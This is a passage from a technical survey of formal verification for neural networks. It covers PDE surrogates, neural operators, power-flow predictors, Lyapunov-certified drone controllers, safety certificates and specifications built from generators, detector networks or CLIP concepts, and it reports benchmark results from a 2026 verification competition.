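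Checking a smooth network across the jump doesn't solve this. If the network's output falls evenly from 1 to 0 over a width *w* and moves at the correct speed, the largest residual is 1/(2*w*). Reducing the width from 0.1 to 0.01 brings the output closer to the true step but raises the largest residual from 5 to 50. The Burgers problems in both tables include some viscosity, so their solutions are steep but smooth.

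The difference between a small residual and an accurate solution also matters in pure mathematics. Ganeshram, Duruisseaux and Anandkumar (2026), in *Self-Similar Singularity of the Euler Equations on $\mathbb{R}^3$*, used a PINN to look for a frictionless flow that breaks down in finite time. They converted the network's answer into piecewise polynomials and proved that the residual is at most on the order of 0.001. They have not yet proved the stability result that would guarantee an exact solution nearby. Around the same time, other groups used language models to construct such breakdowns by different methods.

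### Neural operators between grid points

A PINN solves one problem, so it usually has to be retrained for a new starting temperature. A neural operator can handle many starting functions. In the common Fourier neural operator, each layer splits a function into waves, rescales the low-frequency ones with learned weights and adds them up again. Software represents the function by its values on a grid.

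A verifier that uses only a function's values at grid points can miss changes between them. Hsiang and colleagues give an example with eight grid points on an interval of length 1. Adding 0.1(1 − cos 16π*x*) to the input changes nothing at the grid points but raises the function's average by 0.1. Their example operator preserves averages, so its output rises by 0.1 everywhere, even though the grid-based verifier detects no change in the input.

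Their method instead treats each Fourier layer as an integral. It evaluates the integrand at many points and uses bounds on its derivatives to limit the error between those points. The resulting upper and lower bounds hold at every position, but they apply to an idealised operator with exact integrals, whereas the actual program computes sums on a grid.

For a small one-dimensional Poisson model, Hsiang and colleagues also let the input function vary by 0.001. The guaranteed range of outputs was about five times as wide as the range they found by sampling. They did not attempt this for deep models because the looseness of the guaranteed range grows exponentially with the number of layers.

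Hsiang and colleagues' largest example is a pretrained weather model with 572.5 million parameters. They proved that its six-hour forecast for one July afternoon in 2023 stays below 47.240 °C everywhere in California, including between the model's grid points. The highest value they sampled was 47.194 °C. The proof took 3.64 hours on one GPU. This guarantee is much weaker than local robustness because it covers a single weather state and no variations of it. It also doesn't show that the forecast was right, and the researchers could not check a residual because the model learned from data rather than from a known equation.

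### Conservation of mass and energy

A simulator that creates mass can give plausible results for a few steps and then drift. *Can We Formally Verify Neural PDE Surrogates?* (Baheri and Laguna Peralta, 2026) checks for this error in neural simulators of a substance that flows, spreads and slowly decays in one dimension. The substance's total mass must never increase, and its concentration must never become negative.

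On a fixed grid, a Fourier layer only takes weighted sums, so it can be written as a matrix and the whole network can be passed to Z3, a general-purpose SMT solver. The tests covered ten networks with 85 to 117 parameters and grids of 8 to 32 points. The input set contained all concentrations up to 5 that did not change too sharply from one point to the next.

All ten networks violated the mass law. The specification allowed the average concentration to rise by at most 0.05, but Z3 found inputs for which it rose by 0.12 to 0.64. Z3 also proved that two networks always output positive concentrations, found counterexamples for five, and ran out of time on the other three. The two networks with proofs have no ReLUs, so they are linear functions. Gradient search found negative concentrations for all four networks with ReLUs, including the three on which Z3 ran out of time, so those three also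 violate the property.

The failures are weak evidence of how often good simulators create mass, because Baheri and Laguna Peralta trained only the last layer of each network, on 500 examples. A faster approximate encoding gave proofs of positivity for eight larger networks, but it replaced the Fourier part with a constant, so the proofs do not apply to the networks themselves.

Exact conservation, like exact symmetry, requires weights to match exactly. In a linear network, the total output is a weighted sum of the inputs, and it equals the total input only if every weight in that sum is exactly 1. The specification therefore needs a tolerance unless the designer builds the law into the network.

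No published work appears to prove that an ordinarily trained simulator conserves mass or energy for every starting state in a domain. Hsiang and colleagues leave conservation laws to future work. The closest result is Qin and colleagues' proof that a pendulum model does not gain energy over one time step, for small boxes of states.

### Checking each answer instead of the network

Some users may not need a proof about the network if they can check every answer it gives. *Verifying the Outputs of PDE Solvers* (Dovelos, 2026) does this for the electrical resistance between an electrode and the surrounding heart tissue. The solver must supply a voltage field with the correct boundary values and a current field that conserves charge exactly. The power calculated from the voltage field gives a lower limit on the resistance, and the power calculated from the current field gives an upper limit.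 If both fields are accurate, the limits are close together.

The current conserves charge by construction, because the program derives it from another function in a way that makes inflow and outflow cancel. The checker therefore needs no stability constant. It does not inspect the network's weights, and it accounts for rounding errors.

For a Fourier neural operator trained with this check in mind, the limits were less than 1% apart in all 12 tests inside its training range. Outside that range, the limits were still valid but far apart. Another set of networks gave limits 0.3% to 25% apart outside their training range. On those inputs, statistical intervals meant to contain the true value 90% of the time missed it in all 14 tests.

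The method has so far handled one steady, linear problem. It can't guarantee in advance that the next answer will be accurate, but it can detect when the limits are too wide to support an answer.

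## Controllers and power grids

A network that flies a drone outputs a thrust for each rotor. Whether that thrust is safe depends on the drone's position, its speed and how it will respond, none of which is in the network's weights. Engineers therefore have to combine the network with a mathematical model of the drone's motion and state the property for the combined system. They have to do the same for a network that plans the operation of a power grid, using a model of the physics of alternating current.

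### Predicting the state of a power grid

Grid operators must decide how much each power station should generate. The cheapest plan that meets demand without overloading anything is the solution to an optimisation problem called AC optimal power flow, which takes time to solve because the equations of alternating current are nonlinear. A trained network can predict the solution almost instantly, but its prediction may violate the constraints.

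The ml4acopf benchmark in the 2026 competition covers four types of constraint:

- Power balance: at each junction of the grid, the net power equals the sum of the flows in the connected lines.
- Thermal limits: the flow on each transmission line stays within its limits.
- Generation bounds: each generator's output stays within its range.
- Voltage bounds: each voltage stays within its range.

Power balance is a law of physics, so a real grid can't violate it. A prediction that violates it describes an impossible state, and a grid run on that prediction would settle into a different one. The other three are limits that a real grid can exceed.

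Suppose one generator feeds one customer, whose demand *d* is between 0.8 and 1, and the line between them carries 2 sin θ, where θ is the difference in phase between the voltages at its two ends. A network predicts θ = *d*/2. The imbalance is then

*d* − 2 sin(*d*/2),

which grows with *d* and reaches 0.041 at *d* = 1. A specification that allows an imbalance of 0.05 is true, and one that allows 0.03 is false. Separate ranges for the demand and the flow would only limit the imbalance to 0.22. A straight line below the sine curve keeps the connection to *d* and recovers 0.041.

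In 2020, Andreas Venzke, Spyros Chatzivasileiadis and colleagues computed worst-case violations for DC optimal power flow, a simplified model that replaces sin θ with θ. This makes the physics linear, so one mixed-integer program can encode both the grid and the network's ReLUs and find the largest violation exactly. In the example, the simplified flow is 2θ = *d*, so the largest imbalance in the simplified model would be zero, but the real line would still deliver 4% too little power at full demand.

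The 2026 benchmark keeps the sines and cosines, in extra layers after the prediction. Ladner and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN proved 62 of the 69 specifications and refuted 6, given about ten minutes for each. Vibecheck proved 60, NeuralSAT 45 and PyRAT 34. SuperSimple, which never splits a problem into smaller ones, proved 17. The nine networks have between 4,000 and 680,000 parameters and between 22 and 402 inputs. Each load has two inputs, the active and reactive power it draws, so the largest grid has about 200 loads.

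These results depend on the benchmark's permitted violations and input box sizes, which were adjusted according to whether simple gradient search could easily find a counterexample. The tolerances therefore reflect how hard a violation is to find, rather than how large a violation a grid operator could accept. The six counterexamples show that this search missed some violations.

Each box surrounds a pattern of demand for which a valid plan exists. The paper proposing this property acknowledges that the altered demands inside the box do not exactly match physical laws. If some of these demands have no valid plan, even a perfect network would violate a constraint there. The property requires only that violations stay small.

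### Lyapunov functions

A power-flow network makes one prediction, whereas a controller acts repeatedly, and each action changes the state it receives next. Bounding the system's motion step by step covers only a limited time, and the bounds usually widen with every step. With a Lyapunov function, checking a single step can prove a property for all future time.

Write *x* for the state of the system, such as a drone's position and velocity, and *x⁺* for the state one time step later, after the network has acted. The goal is to bring the system to a resting state *x\**. A Lyapunov function *V* works like a measure of remaining energy. It is zero at *x\** and positive everywhere else. Yang, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback*, choose a box *B* around *x\** and a threshold ρ, and require that for every *x* in *B* with *V(x)* < ρ,

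*V(x⁺)* ≤ (1 − κ)*V(x)*, and *x⁺* is in *B*,

where κ is a small positive constant. The next state then meets the same two requirements as the current one, so the argument applies again at the next step. After *t* steps, *V* is at most (1 − κ)ᵗ times its starting value. With κ = 0.1, it falls below 1% after 44 steps. The states in *B* with *V(x)* < ρ form a certified region of attraction, from which the system always returns to *x\**.

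The verifier doesn't need to check that *V* is positive, because its formula can guarantee this. One option is

*V(x)* = |φ(*x*) − φ(*x\**)| + ‖(ε*I* + *R*ᵀ*R*)(*x* − *x\**)‖₁,

where φ is any network, *R* is a matrix of trainable numbers and ε is a small positive number. The last term is a sum of absolute values that is zero only at *x\**.

The verifier still has to show that every state in the box either has *V(x)* ≥ ρ or satisfies both conditions. Earlier methods required *V* to fall everywhere in the box, then certified the largest region of the form *V(x)* < ρ that fits inside it. Yang, Dai and colleagues show that this can make the certified region smaller than necessary. In their example, a point in the plane moves according to *x⁺* = 0.9*x*, and *V* is its squared distance from the centre. If the box *B* is the square from −1 to 1 in each direction, every state in it stays inside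 and approaches the centre, so their method certifies the whole square, which has area 4. The earlier methods certify only a circle of area 3.14. When the older requirement was used to train a drone controller, gradient search always found counterexamples, because the box included states from which the controller could not be shown to recover.

Proofs are hardest near the resting state, where both sides of the inequality approach zero and splitting may never end. The same problem arose with the energy of the body at rest. For example, a system with a single coordinate might have *x⁺* = 0.9*x* and *V(x)* = |*x*|, and the verifier might have to prove |0.9*x*| ≤ 0.95|*x*|. Linear bounds fail on every interval with zero in its interior, but if the verifier splits exactly at zero, both sides are linear on each half and the proof is immediate. Yang, Dai and colleagues changed the splitting rule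 in α,β-CROWN to favour splits at the resting state.

### Training a controller together with its proof

Yang, Dai and colleagues find a suitable *V* by training it together with the controller. They use a gradient search to find states that violate the conditions, add those states to the training data, and continue training until the search finds no more. They run the verifier only after training, repeating it with different thresholds to find the largest ρ it can prove.

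Training can satisfy the conditions in a useless way by making *V* so large that almost no state lies below the threshold, so the training objective must also reward a large region.

In the most difficult test, a drone moving in a vertical plane had to hold a constant height using a lidar sensor that measures distances along six rays. The controller didn't receive the drone's state, so a second network, called an observer, estimated it from the measurements. The Lyapunov function therefore had to cover both the state and the error in the estimate, a total of eight variables. Verification took 8.9 hours, compared with 1.1 hours for a six-variable drone whose controller received the exact state.

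Removing counterexamples makes the property true at more states but does not tighten the verifier's bounds. *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2024) therefore introduces CT-BaB, a method that trains on the bounds themselves. CT-BaB divides the box of states into small pieces and uses linear bound propagation to compute an upper bound on the violation in each piece. The calculation is differentiable, so training can adjust the weights to lower the bound. After each pass through the pieces, CT-BaB splits those it could not verify along whichever variable reduces the training loss most.

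For the lidar drone, the number of pieces grew from 44,032 to about 20 million during two hours of training, and 94% of the final pieces needed no further splitting. α,β-CROWN then completed the proof starting from these pieces, but when it started from the undivided box, it had not finished after 12 hours.

| System | State variables | Verification time, counterexample training | Verification time, CT-BaB | Growth in certified region | Share of box certified with CT-BaB |
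|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, strong motor | 2 | 33 s | 1.8 s | 2.1 times | 88% |
| Path-following vehicle, tight steering limit | 2 | 34 s | 3.6 s | 1.3 times | 39% |
| Drone, exact state | 6 | 1.1 h | 49 s | 16 times | 1.0% |
| Drone, lidar | 8 | 8.9 h | 0.8 h | 164 times | 0.11% |

The shares in the last column follow from the volumes that Shi and colleagues report. They make the drone regions look smaller than they are, because volume shrinks quickly with the number of variables. An eight-dimensional box with sides 43% as long as the original has about 0.11% of its volume. Even so, a drone that starts at a random state in the box will almost always start outside the certified region, where it may still recover but the proof doesn't guarantee that it will.

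The verification times also leave out training, which often takes longer with CT-BaB. On the lidar drone, CT-BaB was faster even with training included.

A certificate is unreliable if the program that checks it has errors. Yang, Dai and colleagues examined earlier work on a six-variable model of an aircraft taking off vertically and found that its verification code had skipped parts of the box. After they corrected the code, the earlier training method no longer produced a controller that passed. CT-BaB produced one that did, and the complete verification took 16 seconds.

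### The quadrotor benchmark

The LSNC-ReLU benchmark in the 2026 competition uses a drone controller trained with CT-BaB. The drone's flight equations contain sines and cosines, so the benchmark replaces them with a small ReLU network trained to approximate them. The controller, this approximation and the Lyapunov function together form a network with 275 parameters and six inputs, whose only nonlinearities are ReLUs.

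α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck each proved 68 of the 80 specifications and refuted the other 12, with about half a minute for each. NNV found 9 counterexamples and PyRAT found 8, but no other tool proved anything. The network is far smaller than those in the image benchmarks, but the specifications cover large sets of states instead of small boxes around chosen points.

Each specification covers a randomly chosen ring of states, *c₁* < *V(x)* < *c₂*. The rings leave out the resting state, where proofs are hardest. A proof for one ring doesn't cover the states the ring encloses, so on its own it doesn't show that the drone comes to rest. A counterexample matters beyond its own ring, because no region certified using the same conditions can include the state where they fail.

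### Safety certificates

Some systems only have to avoid certain states and don't need to settle at one point. For example, a robot may be free to go anywhere as long as it never hits an obstacle. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Synthesis of Formally Verified Neural Value Function for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, write such a constraint as *h(x)* ≤ 0, where *h* could be the minimum allowed distance from the obstacle minus the actual distance.

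It isn't enough to check that a state satisfies the constraint now. A car one metre behind another and closing at 20 metres per second has not crashed yet, but no brakes can prevent it. A safety certificate is a function *V* that marks out a smaller region, *V(x)* ≤ 0, with two properties:

- if *V(x)* ≤ 0, then *h(x)* ≤ 0, so every state in the region is safe now;
- if *V(x)* ≤ 0, then *V(x⁺)* ≤ 0, so the system never leaves the region.

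Barrier functions are one type of safety certificate. Yang, Hu and colleagues use another, in which *V(x)* is the highest value that *h* will reach if the system starts at *x*. The exact function has both properties, but calculating it on a grid becomes impractical as the number of state variables grows. A network can approximate it, but a verifier then has to check that the approximation has both properties too.

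Yang, Hu and colleagues first train the network to approximate *V*, then remove counterexamples in batches by gradient search, and finally use a mixed-integer solver to find the remaining ones. This training tends to shrink the safe region, sometimes until nothing is left. A state is safe if it satisfies the constraint now and enters the region at the next step, so they counter the shrinkage by penalising the network for leaving such states out.

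The cersyve benchmark is based on this work. It has 12 specifications for networks with 1,000 to 4,000 parameters and two to six state variables, and tools must check both properties over all permitted states. α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck and NeuralSAT each found 6 proofs and 6 counterexamples. PyRAT and CORA missed one proof each, while SuperSimple found every counterexample but proved nothing. The benchmark includes two networks for each control task, one from before the removal of counterexamples and one from after. An even split would be expected if the second stage repaired every certificate, but the totals alone don't confirm that it did.

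### Starting from a proof about the physical system

For some machines, engineers have already proved that a certain way of controlling them is safe. VerSAILLE, a method by Teuber and colleagues, transfers such a proof to a neural network without the need to train a certificate.

The original proof is about a control envelope, a set of rules that permits several actions in each state. In adaptive cruise control, the envelope always permits full braking. It permits constant speed if the gap to the car in front passes one test, and other accelerations if the gap passes another. Engineers can use the theorem prover KeYmaera X to prove that a car following the envelope never hits the car in front, however long the journey lasts. The proof uses differential dynamic logic, a formal language for programs that interact with continuous motion.

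The method then proceeds in three steps:

1. A procedure called ModelPlex turns the envelope into a formula that describes which actions it permits in each state.
2. A verifier checks that the network's action satisfies this formula in every state covered by the proof's invariant, a condition that holds at the start and that the envelope preserves.
3. If the check succeeds, the network only ever does what the envelope permits, so the original safety proof also applies to the network.

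The verifier only has to check a condition on the network's inputs and outputs, such as the braking inequality for cruise control, because the original proof already accounts for the differential equations. That proof also covers the motion between control decisions, whereas the Lyapunov conditions above only compare states one time step apart.

The resulting formulas are usually polynomial, so Teuber and colleagues check them with Mosaic. For aircraft collision avoidance, writing out every combination of the formula's conditions could produce 39 trillion queries. Mosaic groups the unsafe outputs that belong to the same region of inputs, which leaves about 19,000 queries.

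These collision-avoidance networks output advice to climb or descend, unlike the ACAS Xu networks, which output advice to turn. Each has 270 ReLUs, and the previous advice determines which network runs. Teuber and colleagues checked eight of them in encounters where the other aircraft flies level.

| Previous advice | Result | Regions with counterexamples | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do not climb | Proved | None | 0.35 h |
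| Do not descend | Proved | None | 0.28 h |
| Descend at 1,500 ft/min | Refuted | 49,428 | 5.45 h |
| Climb at 1,500 ft/min | Refuted | 34,658 | 5.18 h |
| Strengthen descent to 1,500 ft/min | Refuted | 5,360 | 4.05 h |
| Strengthen climb to 1,500 ft/min | Refuted | 11,323 | 4.89 h |
| Strengthen descent to 2,500 ft/min | Refuted | 5,259 | 3.66 h |
| Strengthen climb to 2,500 ft/min | Refuted | 7,846 | 4.45 h |

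In one counterexample, the pilot is following the system's advice to climb when the network switches to advising a descent. Six seconds later, the aircraft nearly collide. The envelope shows that safe advice existed in such states, so the fault lies with the network.

The proof for "do not climb" needed Mosaic's exact reasoning, because linear approximations alone produced false counterexamples. However, the two successful proofs don't cover the advice "clear of conflict", and once the advice changes, one of the six refuted networks may take over. A less thorough search that let the other aircraft climb or descend also found counterexamples for both proved networks.

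In a second experiment, Teuber and colleagues trained a network to steer an airship in random wind. It performed very well on average in tests, but verification showed that it was unsafe in large parts of the input space, because certain unlikely sequences of gusts could make it fail.

### When the model is wrong

All these proofs concern a model of the physical system. Shi and colleagues assume that the designer knows the dynamics exactly. In Yang, Dai and colleagues' lidar experiment, only the initial state is uncertain, with no sensor noise or wind.

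Some modelling errors do little harm. In the example with *x⁺* = 0.9*x*, if the motor delivers only 60% of the intended correction, then *x⁺* = 0.94*x*. The squared distance falls to 0.88 of its value at each step, which still meets the requirement of 0.9. A constant push does more harm. If wind adds 0.01 at every step, then *x⁺* = 0.9*x* + 0.01, and the system settles at 0.1 instead of 0.

The same reasoning gives a general bound. Suppose the real next state is always within a distance δ of the predicted one, and *V* changes by at most *L* times the distance between two states. Then for the real system

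*V(x⁺)* ≤ (1 − κ)*V(x)* + *L*δ.

This guarantees a decrease only while *V(x)* is above *L*δ/κ. The system still approaches the resting state, but the proof no longer shows that *V(x)* falls below that level. With *V(x)* = |*x*|, κ = 0.1, *L* = 1 and δ = 0.01, the level is 0.1, which is where the wind left the system in the example. The certified region must also be large enough to contain this level, and the system needs a margin of δ at the edges of the box.

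Using this bound requires establishing δ for every state in the region. This matters most for the LSNC-ReLU benchmark, whose flight model is a trained network. The benchmark's description gives no limit on the difference between the learned model and the flight equations, so the 68 proofs apply only to the learned model. Yang, Hu and colleagues also train a network to represent the dynamics. If the equations are available, a verifier could in principle bound the learned model's error in a separate proof. A model learned from flight data has no formula to compare it with, so measurements can only check its error at sampled states.

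The specification can also include the error, by adding an unknown disturbance to the next state and requiring the condition to hold for every disturbance up to δ. Sensor noise can be added to the controller's input in the same way. Each unknown is another input for the verifier to split, so a six-variable system with a disturbance in every variable has twelve inputs. The condition must also exclude a small region around the resting state, because a disturbance there can raise *V* from zero and no controller can prevent it. VerSAILLE can include disturbances in the original proof, as Teuber and colleagues did with the wind acting on the airship.

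The number of state variables limits which systems these methods can handle. Both Yang, Dai and colleagues and Shi and colleagues reached eight state variables in simulation, and they describe larger systems as an open problem. Their drones move only in a vertical plane, while a drone flying freely in three dimensions has twelve state variables, even before an observer adds its estimation errors.

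## Properties that no formula describes

A self-driving car should brake when a stop sign comes into view. Verifying this requires a formula that specifies which arrays of pixels contain a stop sign, at every position, angle and size. Such a formula is very hard to write, and Xie, Kersting and Neider (2022), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, point out that anyone who had one could use it to detect stop signs instead of a neural network.

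Input sets can also be hard to define with a formula. A specification for a camera-based controller should cover realistic images and leave out random noise, but no formula over pixels defines "realistic". Researchers usually use a second trained network to represent the realistic images, so the proof depends on that network too.

### A generator in front of the controller

In *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021) studied a network that keeps a taxiing aircraft on the runway. The network takes an 8-by-16-pixel greyscale image from a camera on the wing and estimates the aircraft's distance *p* from the centre line and its heading error *θ*. A fixed rule then sets the steering angle to −0.74*p* − 0.44*θ*.

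To describe the possible pictures, they trained a generator on 10,000 images from a flight simulator. During training, a second network tries to tell generated images from simulator images, and the generator learns to defeat it. The finished generator *G* takes *p*, *θ* and two latent variables, *z₁* and *z₂*, which stand for whatever else varies, such as how much of a centre-line dash is visible. Joining *G* to the controller *c* reduces 128 inputs to four, and the query becomes:

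for *p* and *θ* in a given cell and *z₁*, *z₂* in [−0.8, 0.8], what are the lowest and highest values of *c(G(p, θ, z₁, z₂))*?

Katz, Corso and colleagues answered this for 16,384 cells. They then used a formula for the aircraft's motion to work out, from the range of steering angles, which cells the aircraft can reach one step later. They proved that an aircraft starting anywhere on the runway with a reasonably small heading error stays on the runway. If the initial heading error is below 10 degrees, the aircraft gets near the centre line within 16 seconds and stays there. The steering range covers all latent values at every step, so the proof holds even if the markings change arbitrarily from one step to the next.

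All of this holds only for pictures the generator can produce. Katz, Corso and colleagues trained one generator that produced only views from between the runway's dashes, a common failure called mode collapse. A proof based on it would not have covered a runway with a dash in view. To detect such gaps, they used a verifier to find the closest generated picture to each training picture. The generator they chose matched the training pictures much more closely than the collapsed one did. Its worst match had the runway's edge line at a slightly wrong angle.

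The proof covers only pictures the generator can produce, however, so it excludes a camera picture that differs from every generated one by even a single grey level. Allowing some noise in each pixel would help, but the paper leaves that to future work. The training pictures also come from one 200-metre stretch of one simulated runway, so the distances don't show how well the generator would work in other weather or at other times of day.

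The latent range originally ran from −1 to 1. The first verification results showed that the generator often produced artefacts near the ends of that range, so the researchers narrowed it to ±0.8, which removes 36% of the latent square. Excluding impossible pictures is reasonable, and the change hardly affected the distances to the training pictures, but it could also remove real views on which the controller fails.

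*Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* still described this substitution as the state of the art in 2024, because no established way to model real-world images mathematically was known. The LinearizeNN benchmark uses the same joined network, so its 59 proofs and one counterexample in 2026 also concern generated runways.

Another competition benchmark, cGAN, tests a generator itself. The generator receives a distance and should draw a car that far ahead, and a second network estimates the distance from the picture. The specification requires the two distances to nearly agree. According to Ladner and colleagues, the best tools proved 8 of the 21 specifications and refuted 12. The generator trained against the second network, so agreement between the distances doesn't guarantee that the picture is right, and either network may cause a disagreement.

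### Learned fog, brightness and shear

A generator can also describe how a given picture might change. Wu, Tagomori and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts*, use one that takes a picture *x* and a latent vector *z* and returns *x* with, for example, more fog. For a picture with label *t*, the specification is

*f(G(x, z))* has class *t* for every *z* of size at most δ.

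This has the same form as putting a rotation formula in front of a classifier, except that *G* has learned the change from examples.

Image generators often end in sigmoids, which keep pixel values in range but are harder to bound than ReLUs. Wu and colleagues first bound each sigmoid between two straight lines. If the verifier finds a counterexample that is impossible with the true sigmoid, they add tighter bounds around that point and try again. For one pair of MNIST networks, branch and bound with the straight lines alone proved robustness up to an average δ of 0.139, and adding the tighter bounds raised this to 0.157.

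The table shows how many of 100 correctly classified pictures they could verify within 20 minutes each.

| Change | Pictures | δ = 0.1 | δ = 0.2 | δ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | MNIST | 99 | 96 | 89 |
| Scale | MNIST | 95 | 84 | 3 |
| Shear | MNIST | 76 | 4 | 0 |
| Rotation | MNIST | 51 | 11 | 1 |
| Brightness | CIFAR-10 | 97 | 96 | 86 |
| Fog | CIFAR-10 | 84 | 64 | 11 |

The rows can't be compared because δ is a distance in the generator's latent space and has no unit. It doesn't correspond to a fixed angle or density of fog, and its effect varies between pictures even for the same generator. An explicit formula is better for rotation because it gives a guarantee in degrees. Learned changes are more useful for fog or snow, which have no simple formula.

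Wu and colleagues also compared training methods on sheared digits. Two of the networks had almost the same accuracy on generated pictures, 78.7% and 79.5%, but at δ = 0.1 the verifier certified 37.0% of the test pictures for the first and 73.8% for the second. A network trained on the generator's own changes did best, with 86.6%.

An earlier theorem supports the use of such generators by showing that, if the training loss is low enough, then with high probability some small *z* produces a picture close to the real changed one. A proof over all inputs requires a stronger guarantee than "with high probability" and "close", and Wu and colleagues accept that the theorem's conditions may fail in practice. They suggest having people inspect the counterexamples to decide whether the classifier or the generator is at fault. Inspection can reveal that a generator produces absurd pictures, but not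 that it never produces dense fog, because no counterexample would then contain dense fog.

The competition's distribution-shift benchmark comes from this work and uses sheared digits. In 2026, six tools solved all 72 problems, proving 64 properties and finding 8 counterexamples. The joined networks have up to 855,000 parameters and 792 inputs, but 784 of the inputs are the pixels of a fixed picture, so only eight can vary. SuperSimple completed 53 of the proofs without splitting. The tools can handle learned input sets of this size, so the main uncertainty is how well the generator represents real shear.

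### Specification networks

Xie and colleagues use the second network inside the condition instead. They train a separate detector *g* for stop signs and require, for every image *x*,

if *g(x)* = "yes", then *f(x)* = "decelerate".

They call *g* a specification network and express such properties in NESAL, the Neuro-Symbolic Assertion Language. A solver treats *f* and *g* together as one larger set of constraints. Supporting this required only modest changes to Marabou. VNN-LIB 2.0 can also express the stop-sign query because it allows several networks in one file.

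False positives and false negatives in *g* have different effects. If *g* answers "yes" to a picture of a red balloon, the verifier may report a counterexample in which the car rightly drives on, and an engineer will notice the error. If *g* misses signs that are half covered by snow, the specification requires nothing for those pictures, so a car that ignores those signs passes. If *g* always answers "no", the property is true for every controller.

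The danger is therefore an error that *f* and *g* share. Xie and colleagues advise training *g* on different data and preferably with a different architecture. They also suggest that regulators or testing bodies could publish reference networks. This would stop developers from choosing a lenient detector, although anything a reference network fails to detect could then be missed in every product checked against it.

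They tested three properties on handwritten digits and on ten classes of German traffic signs:

- If a detector for one class answers "yes", the classifier picks that class.
- If a picture is realistic, the classifier is confident in its answer.
- Two networks with the same task give nearly the same outputs.

For digits, the verifier found a counterexample in every case except one, which timed out. For traffic signs, it proved the first property and refuted the other two for every classifier.

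The proofs for traffic signs are surprising because they cover every possible picture, including noise, where there is no obvious reason for two separately trained networks to agree. Xie and colleagues suggest that the low resolution of 16 by 16 pixels made the property easier to satisfy. Alternatively, the detectors, which have only 15 hidden units, may rarely answer "yes", in which case the property is a very weak requirement. Measuring how often each detector answers "yes" on real signs would help decide between these explanations.

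The second property uses an autoencoder, a network trained to compress its input and then reconstruct it, to identify realistic pictures. An autoencoder reconstructs pictures well if they resemble its training data, so the specification applies only where the reconstruction error is small. The counterexamples for digits were mostly noise without this restriction. The two published examples that satisfy it look more like digits, which would help a developer, although two pictures are little evidence.

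A small reconstruction error doesn't guarantee a realistic picture. Suppose realistic pictures have two equal pixels with values between 0.3 and 0.7, and the autoencoder replaces both pixels with their average. It correctly rejects (0, 1), but it reconstructs (1, 1) perfectly, which is too bright to be realistic. An autoencoder can also reconstruct an unusual but real picture badly, which removes that picture from the input set without warning.

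The German institute appliedAI notes in a commentary that this approach is feasible only for small networks, and that defining, training and verifying the reference networks is also difficult. The classifiers in these experiments had between 10 and 105 hidden units. A stop-sign detector good enough to define the law for a real car would be far larger, and the verifier would have to analyse it along with the controller.

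### Concepts from a vision-language model

A vision-language model such as CLIP avoids the need to train a detector for each concept. It converts both pictures and captions into lists of numbers, called embeddings, so that a picture and a fitting caption point in similar directions. Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues (2024), in *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models*, use these directions to define concepts for a specification language. One of their examples is

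if *f* predicts "truck", then wheels > ears,

which means that the concept "wheels" must be more strongly present than "ears". The aim is to check that the classifier gives its answer for the right reasons.

Mangal and colleagues measure the strength of a concept in a picture as the cosine of the angle between the picture's CLIP embedding and the average embedding of several captions about the concept. Verifying CLIP's image network together with the classifier would be too much work, so they use a fitted map, *Mz* + *d*, to convert the classifier's internal representation *z* of the picture into a CLIP embedding.

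This makes the condition easy to check. If *w* and *e* are the caption directions for wheels and ears, scaled to length 1, then the length of the picture's embedding cancels from both cosines and the condition becomes

(*Mz* + *d*) · (*w* − *e*) > 0.

It is linear in *z*, so a verifier can start from *z* and analyse only the last part of the classifier.

However, the verifier skips the part of the network that turns pixels into *z*. If that part gives a picture of a cat the representation of a truck, the concept check also finds wheels, and the classifier passes. The map can also introduce errors, since Mangal and colleagues fit it to be accurate on average over a set of images, not for every *z*. CLIP's representation of a concept may be wrong as well. If its direction for "wheels" partly reflects roads, a classifier that recognises trucks by the road beneath them satisfies the specification.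 Mangal and colleagues check statistically that the concept strengths match human understanding, which makes such errors less likely but doesn't exclude them.

*Toward Guarantees for Clinical Reasoning in Vision Language Models via Formal Verification*, a 2026 paper on radiology, checks a model's reasoning but not its perception. A vision-language model reports its findings from a scan and then its diagnosis. Another step translates the findings into logical statements, and the solver Z3 checks whether the diagnosis follows from them under a set of clinical rules, which a language model drafted and clinicians corrected. The check can reject a diagnosis that the findings don't support. If the model overlooks a tumour, however, the findings and the diagnosis can both omit it and still be consistent.

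### Sentences as boxes

The safeNLP benchmark applies embeddings to text. One of its two classifiers recognises when a user asks whether they are talking to a machine, since EU law requires a chatbot to answer truthfully. The other deals with medical questions, where bad advice could do harm. The specification should be that each classifier recognises a question however the user words it.

The benchmark includes variants of each sentence, made by changing characters and words and by having a language model rephrase it. A language network called Sentence-BERT turns each variant into a list of 30 numbers. The input set is the smallest box that contains all the variants, and the condition is that every point in it gets the right class.

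The classifiers have only 128 hidden units. In 2026, both α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck solved all 1,080 problems, proving 418 and finding counterexamples for the other 662. SuperSimple's gradient search also found counterexamples for all 662.

It's hard to tell what these counterexamples mean for users. A box in 30 dimensions has more than a billion corners, and the variants of one sentence occupy only a few points in it. As with the boxes around rotated images, a counterexample may correspond to no sentence, or to one with a different meaning. The embedding gap is wider than for the car on the road because no formula converts a point in the box back into a sentence.

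The proofs cover a new wording only if its embedding falls inside the box, and a user may choose a wording whose embedding falls outside it. If one of the language model's variants changed the meaning of the sentence, the specification requires the wrong class for that variant. Adding variants would enlarge the box, which would then cover more wordings but also more points that correspond to no suitable sentence.

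### When people see a different digit

Even a specification with an exact formula can require the wrong thing. Local robustness assumes that a small change in the pixels never changes what the picture shows. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) looked for changes that break this assumption. Such a change stays within the permitted distance and leaves the classifier's answer the same, but people now read a different digit.

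Their program starts with an MNIST digit and takes training pictures of other digits. It shifts, shears and resizes these, rotates them by up to 20 degrees, and picks the one closest to the original. It then moves every pixel of the original towards that picture by no more than the permitted limit. For example, it turns a 1 into a 7 or a 4. The researchers made 100 pictures this way for each limit. One researcher also altered 50 digits by hand in an image editor that enforced the limit.

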